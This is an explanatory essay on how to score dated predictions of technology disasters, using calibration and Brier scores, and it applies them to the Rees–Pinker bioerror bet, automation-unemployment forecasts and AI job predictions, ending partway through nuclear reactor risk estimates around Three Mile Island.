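# How Well Dated Predictions of Technology Disasters Have Held Up

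## What a dated disaster prediction is and how to score one

A dated prediction is a statement that a described event will happen by a stated time. Since the mid-twentieth century, people have made such predictions about many technologies, including predictions that automation would cause mass unemployment, that a reactor would melt down, that computers would fail at the start of 2000, and that AI would cause a catastrophe. Many of the dates have passed, so anyone can compare those predictions with what happened. A fair comparison requires close attention to wording and a little arithmetic.

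Martin Rees, Britain's Astronomer Royal, made one such prediction in 2002. He wagered that bioterror or "bioerror" (an accident with the same effect as an attack) would cause a million casualties within a six-month period starting no later than the end of 2020. The psychologist Steven Pinker bet $400 against him in 2017. Covid-19 then killed well over a million people, but nobody could establish whether the virus had come from an animal or a laboratory. The Star's *The next global disaster is on its way, and we aren’t ready* (2021) declared on 2 June 2021 that Rees had won. Two weeks later, Rees (2021) explained in *Martin Rees and Steven Pinker*, written with Pinker, that they had agreed to leave the bet unsettled until the evidence was clearer.

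### The four parts of a prediction

A prediction needs an event, a threshold, a deadline and a probability before anyone can score it properly. Rees's event was an act of bioterror or a bioerror, which caused trouble because a natural pandemic did not count. His threshold, the size of harm that the event had to reach, was a million casualties, which can include people who fell badly ill and recovered. *Sir Martin Rees and His Thousand-Dollar Bet*, on the blog Hennessy's View, quotes a passage from Rees's own book in which the event kills a million people. An outbreak could easily meet one threshold and miss the other. The deadline, 31 December 2020, was the last day on which the six-month period could begin, so deaths in the spring of 2021 might still have counted.

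Rees stated no probability, so we can check whether his prediction came true but not whether he was too confident. The equal stakes suggest that each side thought it was more likely than not to win, but a $400 bet for charity is weak evidence of what either side believed, and Rees said he fervently hoped to lose.

The wager also lacked good resolution criteria, the written rules for deciding whether a prediction came true. Pinker (2024), in *Betting men*, called it "too-vague-to-settle" and explained that the two men let a question on a public forecasting site decide it. The question, Metaculus' *Before January 1, 2025, will at least two public health agencies claim* (2020), was whether two agencies would call a laboratory origin more likely than not. It resolved No, so Pinker won, although he had told the science writer Matt Ridley in late 2024 that he put the chance of a laboratory leak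 at 0.6, which means he thought it more likely than not that the event had happened.

Detailed rules do not always help. Interest.co.nz reported that the betting sites Kalshi and Polymarket reached opposite verdicts on whether Nvidia's chief executive had been Time's Person of the Year for 2025. Still, a modest question can specify all four parts properly. Metaculus' *Pandemic series* (2016) asked whether there would be at least one reported theft of a potential bioterror agent in the United States by 2020. Forecasters on the site gave it a 15% chance, and it resolved No.

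### Calibration and the Brier score

We can't learn much about whether 15% was a good forecast from a single outcome, but we can judge a long series of forecasts by its calibration. A forecaster is well calibrated if events happen about as often as the stated probabilities imply, so that about one in five of the events given a 20% chance happen. The meteorologist Glenn Brier's *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (1950) made this comparison for 85 forecasts of rain. Rain fell 7% of the time when the stated probability was below 20%, and only half the time when it was 80% or more. The forecasts did separate wetter occasions from drier ones, but the high probabilities were much too high.

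A forecaster can be well calibrated and still know very little. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, give the example of a conclave of 100 cardinals, one of whom will become pope. A forecaster who gives every cardinal a 1% chance is perfectly calibrated but tells us nothing new. A second forecaster gives 10% to each of five front-runners, including the eventual pope, and about 0.5% to each of the others. The second forecast is less well calibrated, because one in five of its 10% predictions comes true, but it is more useful.

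The Brier score, which Brier proposed in the same article, captures more of what we want. In its usual modern form, it is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. A 90% forecast of a disaster that does not happen scores 0.9² = 0.81, and a 10% forecast scores 0.1² = 0.01. If the disaster does happen, the two scores swap. A 50% forecast scores 0.25 either way, and the 15% forecast of a theft scored 0.0225. (Brier himself added up the squared gaps for "rain" and "no rain", so his scores run from 0 to 2 and are twice the modern ones.) In the conclave example, the rival now scores better, with about 0.0085 against 0.0099. The difference can be far larger. *Calibeating* (2022), a paper on the theory of forecasting, compares two forecasters who are both perfectly calibrated in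 the long run, but one has a Brier score of 0 and the other 0.25.

Brier wanted a score that forecasters could not improve by misstating their beliefs. Suppose a forecaster thinks a disaster has a 30% chance. Stating 30% gives an expected score of 0.3 × 0.7² + 0.7 × 0.3² = 0.21, where lower is better. Stating 0% to sound sober gives 0.30, and stating 90% to get people's attention gives 0.57. But people who issue warnings often have reasons to exaggerate that are unrelated to accuracy, and the score matters only to those who expect to be scored.

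The Brier score, on which lower is better, has a serious weakness for rare disasters. If an event has a 5% chance and a forecaster says 5% every time, the expected score is 0.0475, which looks much better than the 0.25 that an equally well-informed forecaster gets on coin tosses. Paleka and colleagues point out that scores are therefore not comparable between sets of questions about events with different frequencies. In *The problem with the Brier score*, the statistician Stephen Jewson gives a more awkward example, in which an event has a one-in-ten chance each time. A forecaster who always says 0% will average 0.10, which beats the 0.1125 of one who always says 25%, even though the first declared the event impossible. A person who dismisses every warning about technology can therefore get excellent Brier scores for decades. Jewson would instead multiply together the probabilities that each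 forecaster gave to what actually happened, so that a single disaster after a forecast of 0% would result in the worst possible score.

### Why one miss proves little

If ten independent disasters each have a 10% chance of happening by their deadlines, the chance that none of them happens is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. A forecaster who gave each of them 10% could therefore see all ten deadlines pass without a disaster and have made no mistake. If the forecaster had given each of them 90%, the same outcome would be strong evidence that those forecasts were too high, because if they were right it would have a probability of 0.1¹⁰, or one in ten billion.

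A single failed 90% forecast should lower our opinion of the forecaster somewhat, but even a perfectly calibrated forecaster's 90% forecasts fail one time in ten. One hit doesn't prove much either, since someone who lists ten independent disasters, each with a 10% chance of happening, has a 65% chance of getting at least one right.

These sums assume that the predictions are independent. Ten predictions that all assume the same rapid spread of a technology will tend to fail together if the spread is slow, and ten misses are then not much more informative than one. The number of cases needed also rises steeply as events get rarer. *Ranking earthquake forecasts using proper scoring rules* (2021) recommends checking in advance whether the expected data could distinguish between two forecasts. Its simulations of events with a one-in-a-thousand chance use between 2,000 and 20,000 cases, which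 is more dated predictions of technology disasters than anyone has.

### Base rate, exposure and annual hazard

The base rate is how often events of a given kind have happened in comparable cases. It is the natural starting point for a forecast and the natural standard for judging one. In Brier's worked example rain fell on three occasions out of ten. Stating 30% every time would have scored 0.42 on his scale, while the actual forecasts scored 0.19, and that gap is a measure of skill. With disasters the hard part is deciding which cases are comparable. Should a forecaster assessing Rees's wager have counted biological attacks, laboratory escapes or all pandemics? Pinker argued that the odds are against any extreme and specific kind of event that has never happened before. Rees thought that rare extremes dominate the total risk and that the worst possible catastrophes have grown with the power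 of science, in which case the past is a poor guide. (Events with no precedent at all need methods of their own.)

Exposure is the number of opportunities for failure, measured in units such as reactor-years, flights or laboratory-years. Rees and Pinker mention many hundreds of laboratories that study and modify dangerous pathogens. Suppose, for illustration, that there are 500 and each has a one-in-10,000 chance of a serious escape in any year. The chance of an escape somewhere is then close to 5% a year. If the number of laboratories doubles, that chance nearly doubles, even if no laboratory becomes less careful. So a forecaster who knows the exact risk per laboratory can still be badly wrong about the date of the first escape if they misjudge how fast the number of laboratories will grow.

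Annual hazard is the chance that an event happens in a given year if it has not happened before. It puts predictions with different deadlines on one scale. If the hazard *h* is the same every year, the probability *P* of at least one event in *n* years is 1 − (1 − *h*)ⁿ, so *h* = 1 − (1 − *P*)^(1/*n*). A 50% chance over 20 years is therefore a hazard of 3.4% a year. Dividing 50 by 20 gives 2.5%, which is too low, because a hazard of 2.5% a year gives only a 40% chance over 20 years. The error is larger for higher probabilities. A 90% chance over 20 years requires a hazard of 10.9% a year, while division gives 4.5%.

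Early years without the disaster are weak evidence against a prediction. If a disaster has a 50% chance of happening within 20 years at a constant hazard, there is a 71% chance that the first ten years pass without it. Keeping the same odds as the deadline approaches implies a much higher annual hazard. Even odds on Rees's event in 2002, with about 18 years left, implied a hazard of about 4% a year. By 2017, when Pinker took the bet and at most four years remained, even odds implied about 16% a year.

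### Why the record is hard to read

People remember spectacularly wrong predictions, so a reader who relies on lists of famous blunders will overcount false alarms. Someone who gives a disaster a 10% chance and then sees nothing happen has made a good forecast, but it makes a dull story. Even people who stand to gain from a prediction can forget it. A blogger on the economics site Econlib described winning a roughly ten-year bet on whether there would be a nuclear exchange somewhere in the world, which he had forgotten until the loser wrote to pay him. Readers who rely on the news will instead overcount disasters, because journalists report events that happen and rarely those that, as expected, did not.

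Pinker's side of the wager drew on the second kind of evidence. He noted that doomsday predictions have all proved false, and gave the Year 2000 bug as an example. Predictions that civilisation will end could hardly have a record of success, because nobody would be left to record it. Lists of false alarms about lesser disasters need checking, and few people check them. Steffen Foss Hansen and Joel Tickner did so in a chapter of the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2013). They examined 88 cases in which governments had allegedly regulated against a danger that didn't warrant it, and confirmed only four: swine flu in the United States in 1976, saccharin, food irradiation and a blight of maize. Most of the others were real risks, open questions, alarms that had led to no regulation, or choices between one risk and another. The agency favours precaution and most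 of its case studies concern warnings that governments ignored, so four in 88 isn't a neutral estimate either, but it is good reason to distrust an unchecked list.

A better design starts with the warnings and sorts them afterwards. In *True Warnings and False Alarms*, Allan Mazur used 30 to 50 years of hindsight to judge 31 health warnings from the 1950s and 1960s about technologies from DDT to contraceptive pills. But these were warnings of hazards, which need not include a date.

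Most warnings do not give both a date and a described event, so they cannot be scored. Rees and Pinker themselves wrote in 2021 that "we can't rule out lab leakage in the future". That is surely true, but no event could prove it wrong. The predictions that can be scored therefore come only from people who were willing to commit themselves, and these people may well be bolder than the average person who worries about such disasters, or better at getting published.

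A warning can also prevent the disaster it predicts, which makes it a self-defeating prediction. Many engineers say this happened with the Year 2000 bug. Suppose an engineer gives a 90% chance of failure unless somebody replaces a part, and somebody replaces it. Scoring this as a failed 90% forecast would be a mistake, because the forecast applied only if nobody replaced the part. But anyone whose predicted disaster did not happen can claim that the warning worked, including those who were wrong. The claim therefore needs evidence of what people changed after the warning and what happened where they changed nothing.

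The cases below, from automation to AI, are also a selected sample. They are remembered because somebody quoted them, mocked them or bet on them, or because a later disaster made them look prescient. The share that failed is therefore not an estimate of how often warnings about technology fail.

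## Automation and mass unemployment, 1949 to 2026

In 1949 Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, gave a rough date for mass unemployment caused by automation. After refusing to advise an industrial corporation on automatic control mechanisms, he wrote on 13 August to Walter Reuther, president of the United Auto Workers. The letter, published online as *Father of Cybernetics Norbert Wiener's Letter to UAW President Walter Reuther* (1949), describes a cheap computer that would use readings from photoelectric cells and thermometers to drive machinery. Wiener thought it would "undoubtedly lead to the factory without employees", including an automatic car assembly line. He guessed that a critical situation was bound to arise in "some ten to twenty years", or between 1959 and 1969. If a war forced industry to replace mobilised workers, he thought large-scale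 unemployment might come within two years.

Wiener gave an event and a range of dates but no threshold, and "bound to" expresses more certainty than "guess". The outcome was clear enough that these problems hardly matter. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' table *Where can I find the unemployment rate for previous years?* (2012), US unemployment averaged 5.9% in the year he wrote, 5.5% in 1959 and 3.5% in 1969. The worst year in his range was 1961, at 6.7%, which was not a disaster on the scale he had in mind. The wartime version is harder to score. The Korean War began in 1950 and unemployment fell to 3.0% by 1952, but it was a limited war that arguably never forced industry to replace its workers with machines, so Wiener's condition may not have been met.

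He was more careful in his book *The Human Use of Human Beings* (1950). In a passage quoted by Language Log, a blog run by linguists, he again gave ten to twenty years, but for the new tools "to come into their own". He added that the dates were largely economic matters, on which he was not an expert. In the letter, he had combined the forecast that factories would adopt the machines with a separate forecast that their workers would then find no other work.

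### The Triple Revolution and the 1966 commission

In March 1964 the Ad Hoc Committee on the Triple Revolution (1964), a group of academics, writers and activists that included the chemist Linus Pauling, sent President Lyndon Johnson a memorandum about "cybernation", their word for the combination of computers and self-regulating machines. They argued that it would allow almost unlimited production with less and less human labour. The committee reasoned that because most people get their income from a job, workers replaced by machines would be unable to buy what the machines made. It wanted the government to guarantee every family an adequate income as a right.

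Its members pointed out that output per hour had risen by more than 3.5% a year from 1961 to 1963, well above the historical average, while unemployment had stayed at or above 5.5%. They estimated that over 8 million people wanted work and had none, twice the official count, which left out anyone who had given up looking. They also calculated that private industry had created only about 200,000 of the 4.3 million new jobs of 1957 to 1962 through its own efforts.

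"The Triple Revolution" (1964) gave no precise timetable, and its signatories wrote that no responsible observer would try to describe the exact pace of automation. Their covering letter referred to "the very near future" and warned of unprecedented disorder unless the government adopted policies like theirs. The government did not adopt their main remedy, a guaranteed income, so they could not later claim that it had prevented the disaster. Average unemployment fell from 5.2% in 1964 to 3.5% in 1969.

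The committee had argued in its memorandum that military and space spending was hiding the true extent of the problem, so it could fairly have replied that the Vietnam War hid more of it by increasing military spending. But the war cannot explain the whole improvement, because unemployment was already down to 4.1% at the end of 1965, and the government's own inquiry gave much of the credit to tax cuts that began in early 1964.

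Congress created that inquiry, the National Commission on Technology, Automation and Economic Progress, in August 1964, and the commission published *Technology and the American Economy* in February 1966. Its members included the economist Robert Solow, Thomas Watson of IBM and Reuther. They wrote that "technology eliminates jobs, not work", and rejected the view that the country would soon produce so much that paid work would become obsolete. They also rejected complacency, because they expected machines to keep displacing particular workers in particular places.

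Their argument rests on simple accounting. If each worker produces more, the same output needs fewer workers, and a growing labour force adds to the number of people who need jobs. Unemployment therefore falls only if

growth of output > growth of productivity + growth of the labour force − fall in average hours worked.

By the commission's figures, productivity was growing by 2.8% a year across the economy, the labour force was about to grow by 1.9% a year, and average hours were falling by 0.3% to 0.4% a year. Output therefore had to grow by about 4.3% to 4.4% a year to stop unemployment from rising. It had grown by only 2.4% a year between 1953 and 1960, and by slightly more than 4.5% a year since. The commission concluded that weak demand for goods and services, rather than faster technological change, had caused the high unemployment of the late 1950s.

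The two accounts differ on whether more demand would help unskilled workers. The Ad Hoc Committee thought a person needed at least a high-school diploma to compete with the new machines, which implies that more demand would do little for people without one. The commission pictured workers in a queue, with the least educated at the back and employers reaching further back as demand grew. In 1965 unemployment fell from 7.6% to 5.9% among workers with eight years of schooling or less, from 4.8% to 4.1% among those who had only finished high school, and from 1.5% to 1.4% among college graduates. The least educated gained most, which fits the commission's account, though one year of a boom is limited evidence.

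The commission also had a better argument about timing, based on studies it had ordered. These suggested that a major discovery might take 14 years to reach its first commercial use and perhaps another five to have a large effect on the economy. Anything that would transform employment by 1975 should therefore already have been visible in 1966. The commission saw no sharp break in technical progress and expected none within ten years.

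The commission's projections for 1975 were less accurate. It projected that 88.7 million people would be in work, assuming unemployment of 3%. The actual rate that year was 8.5%. The commission did not present the 3% as a forecast, but it did assume that governments would not let demand grow slowly again. It had also written that any future rise in unemployment would be the fault of public policy and not of technology, so almost no outcome could have disproved its main thesis.

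The rate has since risen and fallen several times, as the Bureau of Labor Statistics' annual averages show.

| Year | US unemployment | Place in the story |
|---|---|---|
| 1949 | 5.9% | Wiener's letter |
| 1964 | 5.2% | Triple Revolution memorandum |
| 1969 | 3.5% | End of Wiener's range |
| 1975 | 8.5% | End of the commission's projection |
| 1982 | 9.7% | Highest annual rate from 1948 to 2011 |
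| 2000 | 4.0% | Low point after two decades of personal computers |
| 2010 | 9.6% | After the financial crisis |

The high unemployment of 1975 and 1982 is weak evidence for the early predictions. Both years came after Wiener's deadline, and both times employment recovered after the recession. If machines had permanently reduced the amount of work, the unemployment rate should have been higher after each recovery, but by 2000 it was below its 1964 level.

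### Five million unemployed in Britain

The microchip revived the prediction in the late 1970s. Clive Jenkins, who led the British white-collar union ASTMS, and Barrie Sherman, its director of research, published *The Collapse of Work* in 1979. They expected unemployment in Britain to reach about five million, up from about 1.5 million at the time.

Even contemporary readers disagreed about the deadline. Zeman (1979), in *The Impacts of Computer/Communications on Employment in Canada*, a review of the literature for a Canadian research institute, gave it as 1990, but also quoted a passage in which Jenkins and Sherman wrote of the end of the century. Paterson (1979), in *Chippy*, a review for The Spectator, gave only the later date. An earlier report by the union's research department had said the mid-1990s, according to a Guardian article quoted by the socialist writer Harman, in *Is a Machine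 After Your Job?*

The book's job table, which Zeman reproduced, fits the earlier dates better. In it, employment falls from 22.4 million in 1978 to 18.6 million in 1993 and 17.1 million in 2003. If every lost job had added one person to the 1.5 million already unemployed, unemployment would have passed five million by 1993 and reached about 6.7 million by 2003. But Jenkins and Sherman warned readers to treat the figures as guidelines rather than estimates.

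The prediction failed on all three dates. British unemployment peaked at a little over three million in the mid-1980s. Gregg and Wadsworth (2010), two labour economists, describe double-digit unemployment rates in the first half of the 1980s and again in the early 1990s, followed by twelve years of almost continuous decline after 1993. In mid-2008, a year before the earliest deadline, about 75% of people of working age had a job, roughly the same share as at the peaks of 1968, 1978 and 1989.

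Whether other forecasts from the same debate held up depends heavily on the threshold each one set. Zeman lists a 1978 University of Warwick study that predicted 10% unemployment by 1982. That figure was about right, since Britain had double-digit unemployment in those years, but the early 1980s also brought a deep recession and very high interest rates, so the result is poor evidence that microchips were destroying jobs on that scale. Tom Stonier, a professor who took the most extreme view, predicted in 1979 that no more than 10% of the population would be employed within 30 years. One year before that deadline, the employment rate was 75%.

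Jenkins and Sherman predicted that British unemployment would reach about 5 million if the country adopted the microchip and up to 5.5 million if it rejected it. They expected rejection to lead to higher unemployment because British industries would lose out to foreign competitors. People remembered the headline number as a forecast about machines, though it was mostly a forecast about the British economy.

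### What the 47% figure meant

In *The Future of Employment* (2013), Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne of Oxford University estimated that 47% of US jobs were at high risk of automation. The figure probably became the most famous in the debate, and many people who repeated it mistook it for a forecast of job losses.

Frey and Osborne began with descriptions of 702 occupations from O*NET, a US government database. Together with a group of machine-learning researchers, they chose 70 occupations they felt confident about and labelled each by hand as automatable or not, based on whether computer-controlled equipment could do its tasks given enough data. They then trained a statistical model on the 70 labels, using nine features they thought made work hard to automate, such as manual dexterity, originality, persuasion and caring for others. The model gave every occupation a probability of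 being automatable. Frey and Osborne classed occupations above 70% as high risk, and 47% of American workers were in this group.

A score of 90% means that the model gives the occupation a 90% probability of belonging with those the experts labelled automatable. It does not mean that nine in ten of the workers will lose their jobs, or that the occupation has a 90% chance of disappearing by some date. Nobody can calculate a Brier score for these probabilities from employment data, because the data do not show whether a job was automatable. An employer may keep people in an automatable job because they are cheaper than the machine, or because customers prefer them.

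The time limit was also loose. Frey and Osborne wrote that the jobs could be automated over an unspecified number of years, "perhaps a decade or two", and that they were not trying to estimate how many jobs would actually be automated. They were therefore predicting what machines could do by roughly 2023 to 2033, and made no forecast of unemployment. The later date has not yet arrived.

Melanie Arntz, Terry Gregory and Ulrich Zierahn challenged the estimate in a 2016 paper for the OECD, objecting that people with the same job title do different things. A bookkeeper who also deals with clients, for example, is harder to replace than the job title suggests. The researchers used surveys of the tasks that individual workers performed and found that only 9% of US jobs were at high risk. But 9% is also an estimate of exposure, so the gap between the two figures shows how much such estimates depend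 on the method and doesn't show which figure was right.

In 2022 Michael Handel of the Bureau of Labor Statistics examined occupations that writers on automation had often named as threatened, and found little sign of a general acceleration in job losses. This is evidence against the popular reading of Frey and Osborne's 47% figure, which implied that the losses would be well under way by then. It is much weaker evidence against what they actually claimed.

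### AI and professional work

Predictions about AI have shifted the expected job losses from factories and typing pools to professional work. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, forecast that these networks would read scans better than radiologists within five years, and concluded that hospitals should stop training radiologists. Keenable's *AI predictions that missed their deadlines* (2026) lists this as a miss, since radiologists were still in short supply in 2025 and used AI as an aid. The forecast about scans and the conclusion about training need separate scores, because software could read images better than radiologists and still leave them with plenty to do.

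The same list, which includes only failed forecasts, contains one made in 2025 by Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. Public estimates from large companies were around 25% to 30%. As Keenable points out, a prediction that comes true late has still missed its deadline. But for a government planning for lost jobs, a forecast that is a year early is much less wrong than one that gets the direction wrong. The share of code that AI writes also measures how people work and does not show how many programmers there are.

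Amodei also warned in 2025 that AI could reduce entry-level office jobs and raise unemployment. The national unemployment rate is a poor test of the warning about entry-level jobs, because entry-level office workers are a small share of the workforce. Also, a graduate who can't find a job may stay at university or stop looking, and is then not counted as unemployed.

The latest US figures can be read two ways. Unemployment was 4.0% in November 2026 (Rainey, 2026, *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%*). That is far from mass unemployment, and less than half the 8.9% of 2011, shortly before Frey and Osborne wrote. But the rate fell that month because people left the labour force, which had shrunk by a million in a year, while employers cut 6,000 jobs. Carl Weinberg, an economist quoted by Rainey, thought the report "awesomely strong" because most people who want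 work already have it. The Ad Hoc Committee would have taken the same figures as a bad sign. In 1964 it attributed a stable unemployment rate to workers who had given up looking for work.

Both readings are possible, because ageing and lower immigration also shrink a labour force. Choosing between them requires knowing who left and why, and whether young people in the most exposed occupations did worse than those in other occupations. A forecaster who wants credit for a prediction about entry-level work should specify that comparison in advance.

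### Two separate errors

One mistake forecasters of mass unemployment have made is to underestimate how long it takes to turn a principle into equipment that is cheap and reliable enough for most firms to buy. Wiener expected factories without employees by the 1960s, but car makers still employed large numbers of people on their assembly lines decades later. He understood the principle very well, and industry did eventually adopt computer control of the kind he described.

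The other mistake is to misjudge the economy, which forecasters can do even when they are right about the machines. The Ad Hoc Committee correctly observed that productivity was rising fast, but wrongly supposed that demand could not keep up. Zeman gives an example from French banking, insurance and accounting, where researchers expected to find that computers had reduced employment between the mid-1960s and the mid-1970s. Employment had in fact grown, at about half the rate of the volume of services. Each unit of service needed less labour, but customers bought so many more units that firms still hired more people.

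Zeman also identified how the pessimists of the 1970s had produced their numbers. They applied a dramatic case from one company to a whole industry, assumed that every firm would move as fast as the leader, and left out industries that did not yet exist. Paterson's review gives an example of a dramatic case, a plant with 24 workers that made nearly all the beer cans in Australia. Such a plant proves that a factory can run with very few people, but no one can predict from it how many Australians will be out of work, because that depends on what other people do with the money they save on cans.

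The failure of these predictions doesn't guarantee that the next one will fail. Growth in demand creates jobs only while there is work that employers would rather give to a person than to a machine, and in 1966 there was plenty. Zeman himself accepted the economist Wassily Leontief's view that nothing inherent prevents technology from replacing human labour. Someone who thinks AI is different is therefore claiming that machines will become better or cheaper than people at the new jobs as well as the old ones. The record since 1949 is good evidence against forecasts that infer permanent unemployment from displaced workers alone, but weaker evidence against a forecast that defends this further claim.

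### Losses that the national rate hides

A defender of Wiener could reply that he was writing to a union leader about factory workers, and that many of them did lose their jobs. *Norbert Wiener on automation and unemployment*, an online assessment of his prediction, cites a figure of more than a million factory workers who lost their jobs to a first wave of automation, including 160,000 members of Reuther's union. The commission noted that employment in coal mining fell by 46% between 1947 and 1954, and that factories had 700,000 fewer production and maintenance jobs than at the end of the Korean War. Farm machinery had pushed many Black workers off the land and into cities just as the semi-skilled factory jobs there were disappearing.

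The reply is right about the harm, although it is uncertain how much of it machines caused. The commission admitted that it was difficult to separate technology from the other causes of such changes. Coal, for example, was also losing customers to oil and gas. Although the national unemployment rate was low, the commission still recommended an income floor and public jobs for people who could find no other work. Reuther signed the report, but he and four other members added that it lacked urgency.

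The national prediction was still wrong. A forecast that several hundred thousand car workers and miners would lose their jobs by 1969, and that some of their towns would not recover, would have been a different claim, and far fewer job losses would have made it true. It would also have been more useful to Reuther, who could have bargained over retraining and pensions in the plants most at risk.

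## Nuclear accidents and Space Shuttle losses, 1960 to 2011

In 1960, the British novelist and scientist C. P. Snow predicted that several nuclear weapons would go off within ten years, and called this a "certainty". He meant explosions through accident, folly or madness, not the hundreds of tests that governments carried out over the next decade. No such explosions had happened by the end of 1970. Because Snow claimed certainty, his forecast gets a Brier score of 1, the worst possible.

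Snow argued that a bomb was more likely to go off as the number of bombs grew and more states held them. That is a good reason to expect an explosion eventually, but not by a particular date. To be 99% sure of one within ten years, he would have needed to assume a 37% chance each year, and he had no data to support such a figure. The danger was real, though. American bombers carrying hydrogen bombs crashed in Spain in 1966 and in Greenland in 1968, and both times conventional explosives in the bombs blew up without causing a nuclear explosion.

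In 1951 the philosopher Bertrand Russell predicted that by the end of the century, "unless something quite unforeseeable occurs", human life would have ended, civilisation would have collapsed into barbarism, or a single government would hold all the major weapons. None of these happened, but his exception is so broad that almost any outcome would be consistent with the prediction.

Unlike Snow and Russell, engineers who worked on reactors and rockets had records of how often pumps, valves and boosters fail. They could use these records to estimate risk, but many of their estimates turned out to be far too low.

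### How to estimate an accident that has not happened

Probabilistic risk assessment uses the failure rates of ordinary parts to estimate the frequency of a rare accident. An analyst first lists the faults that could start an accident, such as a leak in the pipes that cool a reactor. For each fault, the analyst draws an event tree, which branches at every safety system according to whether that system works. The analyst multiplies the frequency of the starting fault by the probability of each failure along a branch to get the frequency of that sequence. Adding up the frequencies of all the sequences that end in a melted core gives the total frequency of core melts.

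Plants seldom need their safety systems, so analysts rarely have a record of a whole system failing. They therefore use a fault tree, which traces a system's failure back to the broken parts, maintenance mistakes and operator errors that could cause it.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a reactor has a large pipe break once in 10,000 years and a small leak once in 100 years. In either case, the core melts unless at least one of two emergency pumps starts, and each pump fails once in 100 attempts. If the pumps fail independently, both fail once in 10,000 attempts. Large breaks then melt the core once in 100 million years, and small leaks once in a million years. The total chance of a meltdown is 1.01 in a million per year, and small leaks account for 99% of it, although a large break is more alarming.

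### The Reactor Safety Study and Three Mile Island

In 1972, the US Atomic Energy Commission began a study that its successor as regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), describes as the first full-scope assessment of this kind. According to the American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*, Stephen Hanauer, an adviser at the Atomic Energy Commission, wondered, "Do we dare undertake such a study till we really know how?" Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, directed the work, which took 60 people three years. The result was the NRC's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), better known by its report number, WASH-1400.

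Rasmussen's team estimated the chance of a core melt at about one in 20,000 per reactor per year. With the 100 reactors they expected the United States to have by about 1980, the chance of a core melt somewhere in the country would be one in 200 per year, or a little under 10% over 20 years. Commercial reactors of the type they studied had run for only about 200 reactor-years without a core melt, far too few to test the estimate.

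The executive summary put the chance that an accident at one of 100 plants would kill 1,000 people at one in a million a year, about the same as the chance of a meteorite killing that many. The team admitted that nobody could prove the list of accidents was complete, but thought it unlikely that they had missed one that would significantly change the overall risk.

Congressman Morris Udall had misgivings, especially about the summary, and the NRC appointed seven experts under the physicist Harold Lewis to review the work. In *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978) praised the general method but could not tell whether the probabilities were too high or too low. They were confident only that the team had greatly understated its uncertainty, partly because data were scarce and nobody could quantify failures with a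 common cause. On The MacNeil/Lehrer Report's television program *Nuclear Reactors*, Lewis agreed that the findings might be right but that there was no way to measure whether they were.

Supporters were more confident. *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review of the Reactor Safety*, a contractor's report by Science Applications, Inc., concluded that the core estimates were at most a factor of four too low and most likely a factor of 12 too high. It also found the error bars too narrow by a factor of 13, which makes it hard to justify such confidence about the direction of the error.

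On 18 January 1979 Joseph Hendrie, chairman of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, sent Congress a statement withdrawing the commission's endorsement of the Reactor Safety Study's executive summary (Hendrie 1979). The commission also no longer considered the study's estimate of overall risk reliable. Ten weeks later a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania lost cooling water, and about half of its core melted.

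A relief valve had stuck open. The light in the control room showed only that the valve had received a signal to close, so the operators believed it was shut. Emergency pumps started automatically, but they thought the cooling system was filling up and cut the flow from 1,000 gallons a minute to less than 100. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island concluded that the core would have escaped damage if the operators had let the water flow.

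American plants had run for a little more than 400 reactor-years by the time of the Three Mile Island accident in 1979. Rasmussen's estimate of a one-in-20,000 chance of a core melt per reactor per year implied about a 2% chance of one in that time. The accident was therefore evidence that the estimate was too low, though a single event cannot show by how much. Yet the President's Commission wrote that, on Rasmussen's figures, people should have expected an accident like this one within that time. The commission was probably thinking of all small leaks, not only those that melt a core. Rasmussen's team had found that small leaks were much more likely than the large pipe breaks the NRC concentrated on, and could have the same consequences. The NRC had not used that finding systematically when it reviewed reactor designs.

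In a near miss in September 1977, the same kind of valve had stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and operators there also interfered with the emergency cooling. Nothing serious followed because the reactor was at 9% power and somebody closed a backup valve after about 20 minutes. An engineer at the reactor's manufacturer warned in an internal memo that the core might well have been uncovered if the reactor had been at full power. Neither the manufacturer nor the NRC told other plants what their operators should do in the same situation.

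The study's predictions of consequences held up better. Of more than 7.5 million curies of radioactive iodine that left the fuel, only 13 to 17 escaped from the plant. Rasmussen's team had expected the most likely core melt to cause less than $1 million of damage, a figure that excluded damage to the plant and the cost of replacement electricity. The President's Commission estimated the accident's cost at $1 billion to $1.86 billion, almost all of it in those two categories.

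The worldwide record also suggests that one in 20,000 was too low. *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks* (Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett, 2014) counts three core-melt accidents (Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima) in about 15,000 reactor-years. That is one in 5,000, or four times the estimated rate. If the estimate had been right, the chance of three or more accidents in that time would have been about 4%. The comparison is rough, because Rasmussen's team did not study Chernobyl-type Soviet reactors and because three reactors melted at Fukushima, so counting melted cores instead of accidents gives one in 3,000.

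### The 45% estimate

Official estimates of the risk rose after Three Mile Island. *Complacency on Nuclear Safety*, a May 1986 opinion article in the Los Angeles Times, cited safety analyses of several plants and gave about a 45% chance that one of the 100 American plants would have a core meltdown within 20 years. The number appears to have come from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). The watchdog group POGO quotes a commissioner who said in 1985 that the NRC put the chance of another severe accident within 20 years at about 50-50. By 1990 the NRC was advising considerable caution about averages of the estimates it had submitted in 1985.

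A 45% chance of a core melt over 20 years is about 3% a year for the whole country. With 100 reactors, that is one core melt in about 3,300 reactor-years, six times the rate in the Reactor Safety Study.

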